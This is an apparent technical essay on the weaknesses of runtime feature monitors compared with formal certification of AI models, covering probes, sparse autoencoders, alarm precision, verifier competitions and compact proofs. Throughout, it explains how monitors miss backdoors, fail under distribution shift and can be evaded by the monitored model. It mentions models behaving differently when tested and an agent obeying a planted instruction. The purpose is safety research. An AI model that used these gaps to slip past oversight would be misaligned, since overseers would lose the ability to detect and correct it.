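# Runtime feature monitoring as a weaker alternative to static certification of AI models

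## What each approach claims, and why one is weaker

Runtime feature monitoring guards against dangerous behaviour in an AI model while people are using it. A detector reads the model's internal activity and flags any that matches something the developers worry about, such as help with a cyberattack. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all monitor their models in use, though not all in the same way. Static certification is more ambitious. Before release, engineers show from the finished model itself that some mechanism or behaviour cannot occur on any input in a stated set.

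Certification is not currently practical for large language models. If it were, there would be little reason to settle for monitoring. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that applying formal verification directly to large models raises severe problems of scale and equally severe problems of specification, which means writing down exactly what the model must never do. Monitoring is the remaining option, so it matters how much weaker its claim is.

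### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. These computed numbers are called activations. A typical model has thousands of them per token at each layer, and they are hard to interpret individually because a single unit (one position in the list) often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it gives each concept a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept.

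Engineers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to recover those directions. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the design into an encoder, a decoder and a loss function. In slightly simplified notation, the encoder and decoder that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* are:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Vz + c

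Here x is the list of activations and z is a much longer list of feature values. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a feature is active when its entry in z is above zero. Training sets the numbers in W, V, b and c. Each column of V is the direction of one feature, so the second line rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of feature directions. The loss function is ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises differences between the original and rebuilt activations, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. He and colleagues worked with a variant that gives each feature its own threshold and penalises the number of active features directly. For the smallest model in their study, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time.

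The reconstruction error, x − x′, is the part of x that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Two common ways to measure it are the share of the variation in x that x′ captures and how much worse the model predicts text when engineers replace x with x′. These measures can disagree. He et al. found that allowing more active features barely changed the first but generally improved the second, which suggests that x′ can be numerically close to x and still lose something the model uses. A mechanism that operates in the reconstruction error has no dictionary feature to activate, so a feature monitor would miss it.

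A probe skips the dictionary. It is a small classifier that engineers train on the model's activations, using examples that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. The simplest kind is linear. In the version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, the probe takes a weighted sum of each token's activations and averages over the n tokens of the prompt:

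s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

flag if σ(s + a) > τ

Training sets the weights w and the constant a. The function σ maps the score to the range from 0 to 1, and the operator picks the threshold τ. A lower τ catches more harm and raises more false alarms. Running the probe adds very little compute, since the model computes its activations anyway.

A runtime feature monitor can use either a probe or a sparse autoencoder. To build a probe, someone has to know in advance what to look for and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, and people work out afterwards what those features correspond to.

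### The two claims

Write M for the mechanism that someone wants to guard against. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on special inputs called triggers. A certificate is a proof of this statement about a set of inputs D:

> For every input x in D, M does not act on x.

Verification researchers more often phrase the property in terms of outputs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the standard form: if the input lies in one set, the output lies in another. The best-known instance is adversarial robustness, where the proof shows that no change below a certain size can alter the network's classification of a given input. Such a proof is what the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls a worst-case guarantee. It holds for every input in D, no matter how unusual the input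 is or who chose it.

The guarantee covers only the inputs in D, so a proof over a set that leaves out the trigger is correct but of no use against the backdoor. Rounding can also make the network on the chip behave differently from the network in the proof. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use between layers, never decreases as x grows. Manino and colleagues show that in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a very slightly larger x. Rounding errors like this accumulate, and they are large enough to invalidate many existing proofs. The proofs also require a lot of computation. For the most popular kinds of network and property, the decision problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and networks of more than a few million neurons remain difficult.

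Someone who deploys a monitor claims much less:

> If M acts on the current input, the monitor raises a flag with probability at least r, in time for a response. If M does not act, the monitor raises a flag with probability at most f.

A probe's output is fixed for a given set of activations, so the probabilities r and f are frequencies over a population of cases, which developers estimate by running the monitor on a sample. Because the monitor's claim depends on that population, as a certificate does not, it can fail under distribution shift, when the data in use differs from the data that developers built the monitor on. It can also fail through evasion, when a user or the monitored model itself adapts so that harmful activity escapes the monitor. An attacker can search for the cases the monitor misses, so an r of 0.99 on a test sample does not mean that the monitor will catch 99% of attacks.

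The certificate implies the monitor's claim, but the monitor's claim does not imply the certificate. If the certificate has been proved, even a device that never flags anything satisfies the monitor's claim on every input in D, because there are no harmful cases to miss and it raises no false alarms. But a perfect monitor, with r = 1 and f = 0, is compatible with a model that has many dangerous mechanisms, all of which act from time to time and get caught.

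A runtime monitor has to flag harmful behaviour early enough to prevent the harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines when a flag is timely. Its monitors read transcripts rather than activations, but the same definition applies to feature monitors. In its running example, an AI agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 of a conversation and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between those two messages is timely. A flag at message 1 is early, because it would have stopped the agent before it did anything wrong, and one at message 71 is late, because the data has already gone. The share of harmful runs that a monitor flags therefore includes early and late flags as well as timely ones, and the goal is to maximise the timely share while keeping false alarms under a fixed limit. The window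 for a timely flag can be short, with a median of two messages for attacks through malicious text in a tool's output.

Even a timely flag protects only if a person or program responds correctly, by stopping the run, refusing the request or calling in a reviewer. A certificate doesn't depend on a response because it rules out the behavior in advance.

### The same contrast in ordinary software

Computer scientists studied much of this comparison before anyone applied it to AI. Verification techniques such as model checking test every possible run of a program against a stated property, while runtime verification checks only the run in progress. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) explains why runtime verification takes much less computation. For non-deterministic finite automata, a standard class of abstract machines, checking whether all runs satisfy a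 property is PSPACE-complete, and the known methods for such problems take exponential time. Checking a single run is NLOGSPACE-complete, which is easy by comparison. A monitor also needs no mathematical model of the system, because it observes the real program in its real environment, and it never has to check inputs that do not occur. This greatly reduces the checking needed for language models, since nearly all the text that someone could type will never reach the model.

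Runtime monitoring is weaker in part because the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a property holds. Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor needs three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For the property "this bad event never happens", the verdict becomes permanently false at the first bad event. Until then it stays inconclusive, however long the program has behaved, because the next step might be the bad one. Similarly, if a backdoored model has served a million users without meeting its trigger, the monitor is correct to have raised no alarm, but its output doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor.

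Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives three conditions a rule must meet for a monitor to enforce it, if the monitor can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break the rule. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, because the monitor has no access to the runs that might have happened instead. A run that has broken the rule must stay in breach however it continues, because the monitor cannot wait to see whether later steps make up for the breach. And every breach must be detectable after finitely many steps. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, a technical term for rules of the form "no bad thing happens".

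A monitor that watches a single run can enforce the rule "no one reads a file without permission," but not "no user is locked out forever," because at any given moment the user might still get in later. It also can't enforce rules about information flow, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on whether its output would have been different had the secret been different, which requires comparing runs. For the same reason, it can't settle many concerns about AI models, such as whether a model gives worse answers to one group of users than to another, or behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested.

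A monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A breach is easy to define and detect, but the monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time. Schneider also requires that the program be unable to tamper with the monitor or its inputs. An activation monitor only partly meets this requirement, because its code can be kept out of the model's reach but its inputs are numbers the model itself produces.

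*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) later corrected problems in the earlier account and better described what execution monitors can enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which applies the theory to AI agents that use software tools, notes that monitors able to suppress a program's actions and reinsert them later can enforce a wider class of rules than monitors that can only halt the program. None of this lets a monitor establish what a program would do on an input the program has not received.

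### The claim a monitor still needs in advance

Monitoring also depends on prior claims about the model. Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor watches for an event called Send, and the rule works only if Send covers every way the program can send a message. Some of these may be, in Schneider's phrase, "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and someone has to find them all before the program runs.

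The corresponding claim for a feature monitor is that the feature fires whenever the mechanism acts. Taken strictly, this is also a claim about every input in D. A proof of it would be a certificate, though a smaller one, covering the link between mechanism and feature instead of the mechanism's absence. In practice nobody proves it, and developers instead measure how often the feature fires on known examples and report the frequency, which is where r comes from. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that a monitor for a robot or vehicle is only as valid as the representation it reads, and that calibrating its threshold on test data does not provide a formal guarantee.

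A unit in a sparse autoencoder can fail to fire even when the concept it seems to track is present. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes an experiment with a few artificial features whose true values the researchers controlled. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the autoencoder learned a unit that tracked feature 0 except when feature 1 was also present. In those cases, the unit for feature 1 represented both features. The paper also includes a proof that this arrangement lowers the training loss when one concept implies another, so more training of the same kind should not be expected to close the gap. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a "starts with S" unit that might fire on 95% of words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

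In the same way, a feature that people have labelled "deception" might fire on deception in general but miss one particular kind, because that kind has its own feature. Someone who inspects only the examples on which the feature fires would see nothing wrong. Finding the examples it misses requires an independent way of knowing where deception occurred. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by building artificial data with 16,384 known features and scoring each learned unit as a detector of its nearest true feature, but no such list of true features exists for real language models.

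### Recall, false alarms and precision

Four quantities describe how a monitor performs. Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that it flags, and corresponds to r above. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate, p, is the share of all cases that are truly harmful. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, and it is what the people who review the flags experience. The other three determine it:

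precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Take a million cases, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would open more than a hundred flagged cases for each real one. Raising recall to 100% would still leave precision just under 1%. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more, but it would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, from 1% to about 0.009%, for half of the flags to be genuine.

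Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts are false. If reviewers did the same, the whole system could have far lower recall than the monitor alone.

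Test sets tend to hide the problem because, as Pramod and colleagues point out, misuse is rare in the world but common in any benchmark built to study it. They therefore report recall at a fixed false-positive limit of 10% and avoid scores that depend on the mix of cases. That limit is reasonable for comparing monitors with one another, but at the base rate in the table it would produce nearly 100,000 false flags and a precision below 0.1%.

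A common remedy is a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues use a probe with two thresholds. A case that scores below the lower threshold goes through, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as harmful, and a language model classifies the prompts in between. If the probe in the table only passed the cases it flagged to a second stage, that stage would have to check about 1% of the traffic, and it could not recover the ten cases that the probe had let through.

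All of these rates depend on what counts as a case. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that an AI agent may give its monitor many chances to raise a false alarm within one task. If each chance carries a 5% risk and the risks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in ten chances is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer should report this per-task rate, rather than the 5% rate, to a customer who is concerned with how many tasks are interrupted.

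Gao also calculates how much data a developer needs to guarantee a maximum false-positive rate. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. With fewer cases, this method cannot support the guarantee at 95% confidence, however good the monitor is. The guarantee holds only while the cases the monitor sees in use resemble those used to set the threshold.

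In one of Gao's tests, the data used to set the monitors' alarm thresholds did not resemble the test data closely enough. The monitors read the activations of a small agent that had just received a planted malicious instruction, and had to predict, for each of ten attempts at the same task, whether the agent would carry the instruction out. Gao counted a task as a false alarm if a monitor flagged any harmless attempt at it. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% for one monitor and 20.0% for another. A third monitor scored a harmful attempt above a harmless one about 92% of the time, yet at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. A developer who saw only the 92% figure would have expected much better detection, though the result is only suggestive because Gao had set 40 such cases in advance as the minimum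 for a firm conclusion.

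## Proving what a small network does from its weights

Certification involves no thresholds or false alarms, and for small networks it already works. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training sets. It takes five numbers describing the situation and returns five scores, one for each possible piece of advice. An engineer might want to know that whenever another aircraft is within some range of distances and angles, the network never advises turning towards it. In the notation of Manino and colleagues, the statement to prove is

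x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

where f is the network, D_in is the range of situations and D_out is the set of acceptable scores.

### What current tools can verify

Each neuron in these networks either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. If each neuron were fixed in one of these two states, the whole network would be a linear function and easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, and although most never occur, the tool has to prove that they don't, which is why the worst case is exponential.

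The best tools avoid listing combinations for as long as they can. They work layer by layer, calculating upper and lower bounds on every neuron that hold for all of D_in. If the bounds on the output fall inside D_out, the proof is finished. If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem in two, for example by whether one neuron is on or off, and bounds each half separately. Hard problems need a great many splits.

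An annual competition compares these tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track, often with less than two minutes for each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. That success rate partly reflects the choice of problems, because a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. On a harder set of 60,000 checks, the same tool ran out of time on 5%, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

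The size of network the tools can handle depends heavily on D_in. The largest in 2026 was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its 18 problems start from changes to a single pixel. A benchmark of vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of language models, used networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Its designers also replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. Language models have billions of parameters and usually far more layers.

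Most of the image problems concern adversarial robustness around a single picture, so a proof for one picture gives no guarantee about another. The same limit applies to text. In a benchmark on chatbot safety, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons sorts the lists into two classes. The proof covers only the classifier, not the language model, and only for a box of inputs around the paraphrases of one sentence. Proofs over a whole input space are more realistic for small control networks, such as those for robots, which may have only two to six inputs.

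Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, which anyone can run through the network. Tools do not yet have to supply comparable evidence when they report a proof, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

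In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a claim about every input a model could receive. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had about 8,300 parameters, one layer and one attention head, the component that moves information between tokens. On average, the models answered 99.92% of sequences correctly.

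The aim was to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so one way to prove a bound is to run the model on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by more than 64.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models compute the answer. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. On average, an increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the model usually outputs the largest one.

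One shortcut uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Any sequence has simpler versions that keep its largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number from it. If the model answers all of these correctly, it must also answer the original correctly, so checking sequences with at most three distinct numbers is enough.

Even shorter proofs bound parts of the calculation separately instead of going through all the triples. Suppose the quantity of interest is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the proof can vary only two numbers at a time. Minimising f and g separately gives a valid bound, but the two minima may occur at different values of y, which is impossible in a real sequence. When g depends mostly on y, moving its average over z into the first term gives a better bound, because only a small remainder is left to bound in the second. This change alone doubled the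 accuracy that Gross and colleagues could certify.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with averaging | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. At the same proof length, bounds tended to be tighter when the explanation fitted the model better, meaning that the model's attention was closer to the simple pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. If the explanation is poor or even wrong, the bound will be too low to be useful, but it will still be true.

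A lower bound on accuracy is also weaker than the certificate someone would want before release, which is that the model has no backdoor. A certified accuracy of 95.3% allows mistakes on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and a backdoor may need only one of them, so the bound would have to reach 100% to rule a backdoor out.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices together, and each is roughly a simple pattern plus small leftovers with no known structure. These leftovers do little harm in the real model, but unless someone can show why, a proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, this worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound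 became worthless. Multiplying the matrices out in full avoids the problem but makes the proof longer. The researchers speculate that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the noise stays small.

Later work has run into the same difficulty. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) addresses a practical bottleneck, which is that someone had to write each proof by hand for each model and task. It sets out a way to generate the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers. If ε₁ is the largest possible error after layer 1, ε₂ after layer 2 and so on, then

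εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify a difference between two inputs, and tₗ is the new error at that layer. If K were 2 at every layer, the proof would have to allow for an early error growing a billionfold over 30 layers, even if it hardly grew in practice. The experiments used small language models, including one with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative within some single layers but not for a whole model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also describes compact proofs as limited to small models for now.

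### Bilinear layers

Another approach is to change the network so that its weights are easier to analyse. Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's activations separately. It normally applies a function such as ReLU, which is what creates all the on/off combinations. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied MLPs that multiply two linear functions instead:

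g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. Every output is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any direction in the output, the value can be written as xᵀBx, where B is a symmetric matrix that follows directly from the weights. Linear algebra splits this into separate terms:

xᵀBx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

The v's are the eigenvectors of B, which are perpendicular and have length 1, and the λ's are its eigenvalues. Finding them doesn't require running the model on any data.

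Take a layer with two inputs and B = [[1, 2], [2, −2]], so that the output is x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − 2x₂². The eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − 6 = 0, which gives 2 and −3. The eigenvectors are (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5. If a and b are the components of x along them, then

output = 2a² − 3b², and a² + b² = the squared length of x

For an input of length at most 1, a² is at most 1 and the second term can only reduce the total, so the output cannot exceed 2. It reaches 2 at x = (2, 1)/√5. Suppose a dangerous behaviour occurs only if this output reaches 2.5. The calculation rules out that behaviour for every input of length at most 1, including untested inputs. It does not cover longer inputs, because an input of length 1.2 in the direction (2, 1) gives an output of 2.88.

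The method remains practical for a layer with thousands of inputs, because the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs. It depends on D_in being a ball, meaning all inputs up to some length. Maximizing a quadratic over a box, the usual region in verification problems, is NP-hard in general.

Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors mainly to understand networks, and found that a few eigenvectors often account for most of what a layer does. In a classifier of handwritten digits, keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. They also tried a public challenge to recover the hidden rule behind a classifier's labels. The method does not work on the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. They recovered the rule from a single large eigenvalue. The labels depended on an image's similarity to one particular image of a "1"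 or to its negative.

In another test, they used the weights of a digit classifier to construct patterns that made it misread images. Some of the patterns used only pixels near the edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of the images, so ordinary test images would rarely have revealed the weakness.

The results for language models are weaker. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, Pearce and colleagues found a group of weights that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". The two largest eigenvectors predicted the activation of the relevant feature with a correlation of 0.66. This is good evidence about how the layer works, but it doesn't bound the layer's outputs. They suggest that one could plausibly prove such bounds by measuring the weights that an explanation leaves out. Their analysis of deeper models also takes its output directions from sparse autoencoders,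 which need data to train.

### Why the method stops at one layer

Two stacked bilinear layers give a polynomial of degree 4 in the original input, three give degree 8, and thirty give a degree above one billion. Eigenvalues provide the exact maximum only for degree 2, and finding the maximum over a ball at degree 4 is NP-hard in general. An engineer could bound each layer separately, but each bound would have to allow for the worst possible output of the previous layer, and the errors would compound as they do in compact proofs.

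Attention makes the proof harder because its output is not a polynomial function of its input. To decide how much weight each token gets, the model takes exponentials of products between tokens and divides by their sum. Normalisation rescales each token's activations to a standard size. This limits the length of the input to the next layer, so an eigenvalue bound on that one layer can hold for any text. But the rescaling divides by a quantity that depends on the input, and when that quantity is small, the division magnifies errors from earlier layers.

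Some recent methods do handle these operations over small regions. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) follow a set of possible activations through transformer blocks while exactly preserving the facts that attention weights sum to one and normalised activations average to zero. This lets them ask, for example, whether the most-attended tokens stay the same under every change in a bounded set around one input.

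In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verification to sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and other language models, proving limits on the reconstruction error when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. A feature monitor would need such guarantees, because a small rewording should not make a safety-relevant feature disappear. The guarantees became weaker in later layers, and attacks showed that the actual errors grew too. Retraining one autoencoder for the purpose cut the certified error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word after 21% of single-synonym replacements.

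Existing verifiers cannot propagate the set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed a new set at each layer from the activations of the altered sentences. These proofs therefore do not cover the full computation from the text to the feature.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers usually find one by running a discovery algorithm on a set of examples, and swapping a few examples can change the result. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guarantees stability against such swaps.

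In their image experiments, they deleted each example with probability 0.6, ran the discovery algorithm on those that remained, and repeated this 1,000 times. A component counts as certified in if the algorithm would select it with probability above 95%, and as certified out if it would leave it out with probability above 95%. The method abstains on the rest. With 99.9% confidence, these decisions stay the same for any set of examples that differs from the original by at most r additions, deletions or substitutions, where

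r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With the threshold τ at 0.95 and the deletion probability p at 0.6, the ratio is about 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. Larger example sets allowed a radius of up to 59. On three language tasks with GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits while using 38% to 75% fewer connections.

This guarantee does not show that a mechanism is absent, because it covers changes to the researchers' examples, not every input the model might receive. If none of the examples contains the backdoor's trigger, the components behind the backdoor may never activate. The algorithm will then leave them out every time, and they could be certified out with high confidence. Anani and colleagues observed that certified-out neurons rarely fired on the examples, and warn that readers could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account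 of the model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to proving that a mechanism is absent. It uses neural network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full model across a continuous region of inputs. Within that region, a mechanism outside the circuit cannot change the output by more than the permitted difference. The experiments covered vision models, and Anani and colleagues note that relying on exact verifiers limits the method to small models and datasets.

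### Proofs by AI systems

If the labour of writing proofs is a bottleneck, AI systems might remove it. A team at Stony Brook University has already used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition with 3,108 problems settled, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it in the main track.

AI systems have also proved theorems about transformers. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent about nine and a half hours studying which yes-or-no functions attention heads can compute. It derived several theorems, including a lower bound on the number of heads a function needs. A model then translated the results into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. These theorems describe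 what the architecture can express but do not establish what a particular model learned in training.

AI systems seem well suited to writing compact proofs, since the bound is valid whoever proposes the explanation, and a more capable system could try many more explanations than a person. But that helps only if a short proof exists. If Gross and colleagues are right that there is often no short reason why a model's noise stays small, even a better prover would often have no short proof to find.

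## Listing a large model's features to show that one is missing

Compact proofs stall on the parts of a network that nobody can explain. A more ambitious proposal is to explain the whole network first, by listing all its features, and then check the list for anything dangerous. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described this as a long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which had sketched the idea a year earlier.

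Olah wanted to support claims such as "a model will never lie", which cover every possible input. Nobody can check all the inputs or all the internal states. A layer of 4,000 units has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ states even if each unit is only high or low. A list of the model's features might have millions or billions of entries, but a program could check them all.

### The argument and its premises

The aim can't be to show that a model has no feature for deception, because a model that can summarise a spy novel has to represent deception somehow. The claim would have to be about circuits, for example that no deception feature plays a part in choosing what the model tells its user. With M for the dangerous mechanism and D for the set of inputs, as before, the argument goes roughly like this:

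1. The list contains every feature that the model can use on any input in D.
2. The labels are right: each feature is active when its concept is present and inactive when it is not.
3. M cannot act except through listed features, in a way that their labels would reveal.
4. No circuit made from the listed features carries out M.

It follows that M does not act on any input in D. If the premises held for all text, this would be a far stronger certificate than any existing proof about a language model. But each premise is a claim about every input, so a single exception invalidates the argument. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said the research direction had a significant chance of failing.

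Superposition makes a large model's features hard to list, because listing the model's units doesn't identify its features. Sparse autoencoders were Anthropic's main tool for recovering them.

### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from halfway through the model. Many of the features were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

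| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Left in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The features included ones for security holes and backdoors in code, lying, hiding one's strength, flattery, scam emails and biological weapons.

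Templeton and colleagues tested whether these features affected the model's behaviour by forcing some of them to unusually high values. When they set the unsafe-code feature to five times its normal maximum, the model wrote code with a buffer overflow, a common security bug. When they turned up the scam feature, it wrote a scam email that its safety training would normally have prevented.

These results reveal little about how dangerous the model was. Templeton and colleagues distinguish knowing about lies from being capable of lying and from actually lying. Any model trained on a broad range of text should have such features, so they thought it was more useful to ask when the features activate. A monitor can check this for the biological weapons feature even if nobody has found the model's other features, whereas arguing that a feature is absent requires finding all of them.

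Templeton and colleagues said they had not found all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. The model could name every London borough when asked, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of a full list, even for the single layer they studied. With the methods of 2024, finding every feature in every layer would have taken much more computation than training the model.

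### Features missing from the list

Rare concepts are the most likely to lack a feature. Templeton and colleagues compared how often chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in the training text with whether each had its own feature. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of features in use. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion features in use, more than 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had. The amount of training data would probably have to grow in proportion. A backdoor is even harder to capture, because its trigger may never occur in the text used to train the autoencoder.

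If rarity were the only problem, larger dictionaries would eventually solve it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that they might not. They studied the reconstruction error of hundreds of autoencoders for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each, they fitted the best linear map from the activations to the error, which divides the activations into three parts:

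x = x′ + (error predictable by a linear map) + (remaining error)

The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. This part probably includes ordinary features that the dictionary has not learned, and it shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the remaining "nonlinear" error stayed about the same size across dictionaries of very different widths when the number of active features was fixed. If that trend continues, no dictionary of this kind will be large enough to remove it. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

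When Engels and colleagues put reconstructed activations back into the network, the nonlinear error worsened the model's predictions in proportion to the error's size. New autoencoders trained on this error reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable features. Using the features of earlier layers reduced the error somewhat, so the floor on the error may come from current autoencoders rather than the activations themselves.

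One possible explanation is that some of what a model represents is not sparse. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* contains a relevant proof. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers activations with two components: a cue that lies along one direction, and a pattern spread evenly over about k directions. An autoencoder that keeps only the K strongest features recovers the cue easily, but the share of the pattern it can recover is at most of the order of

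(K log k) / k

With K = 50 and k = 4,000 this is about 10%, and it falls towards zero as k grows. If a harmful behaviour had both components, the dictionary could list a word that often accompanies the behaviour but lose most of the rest.

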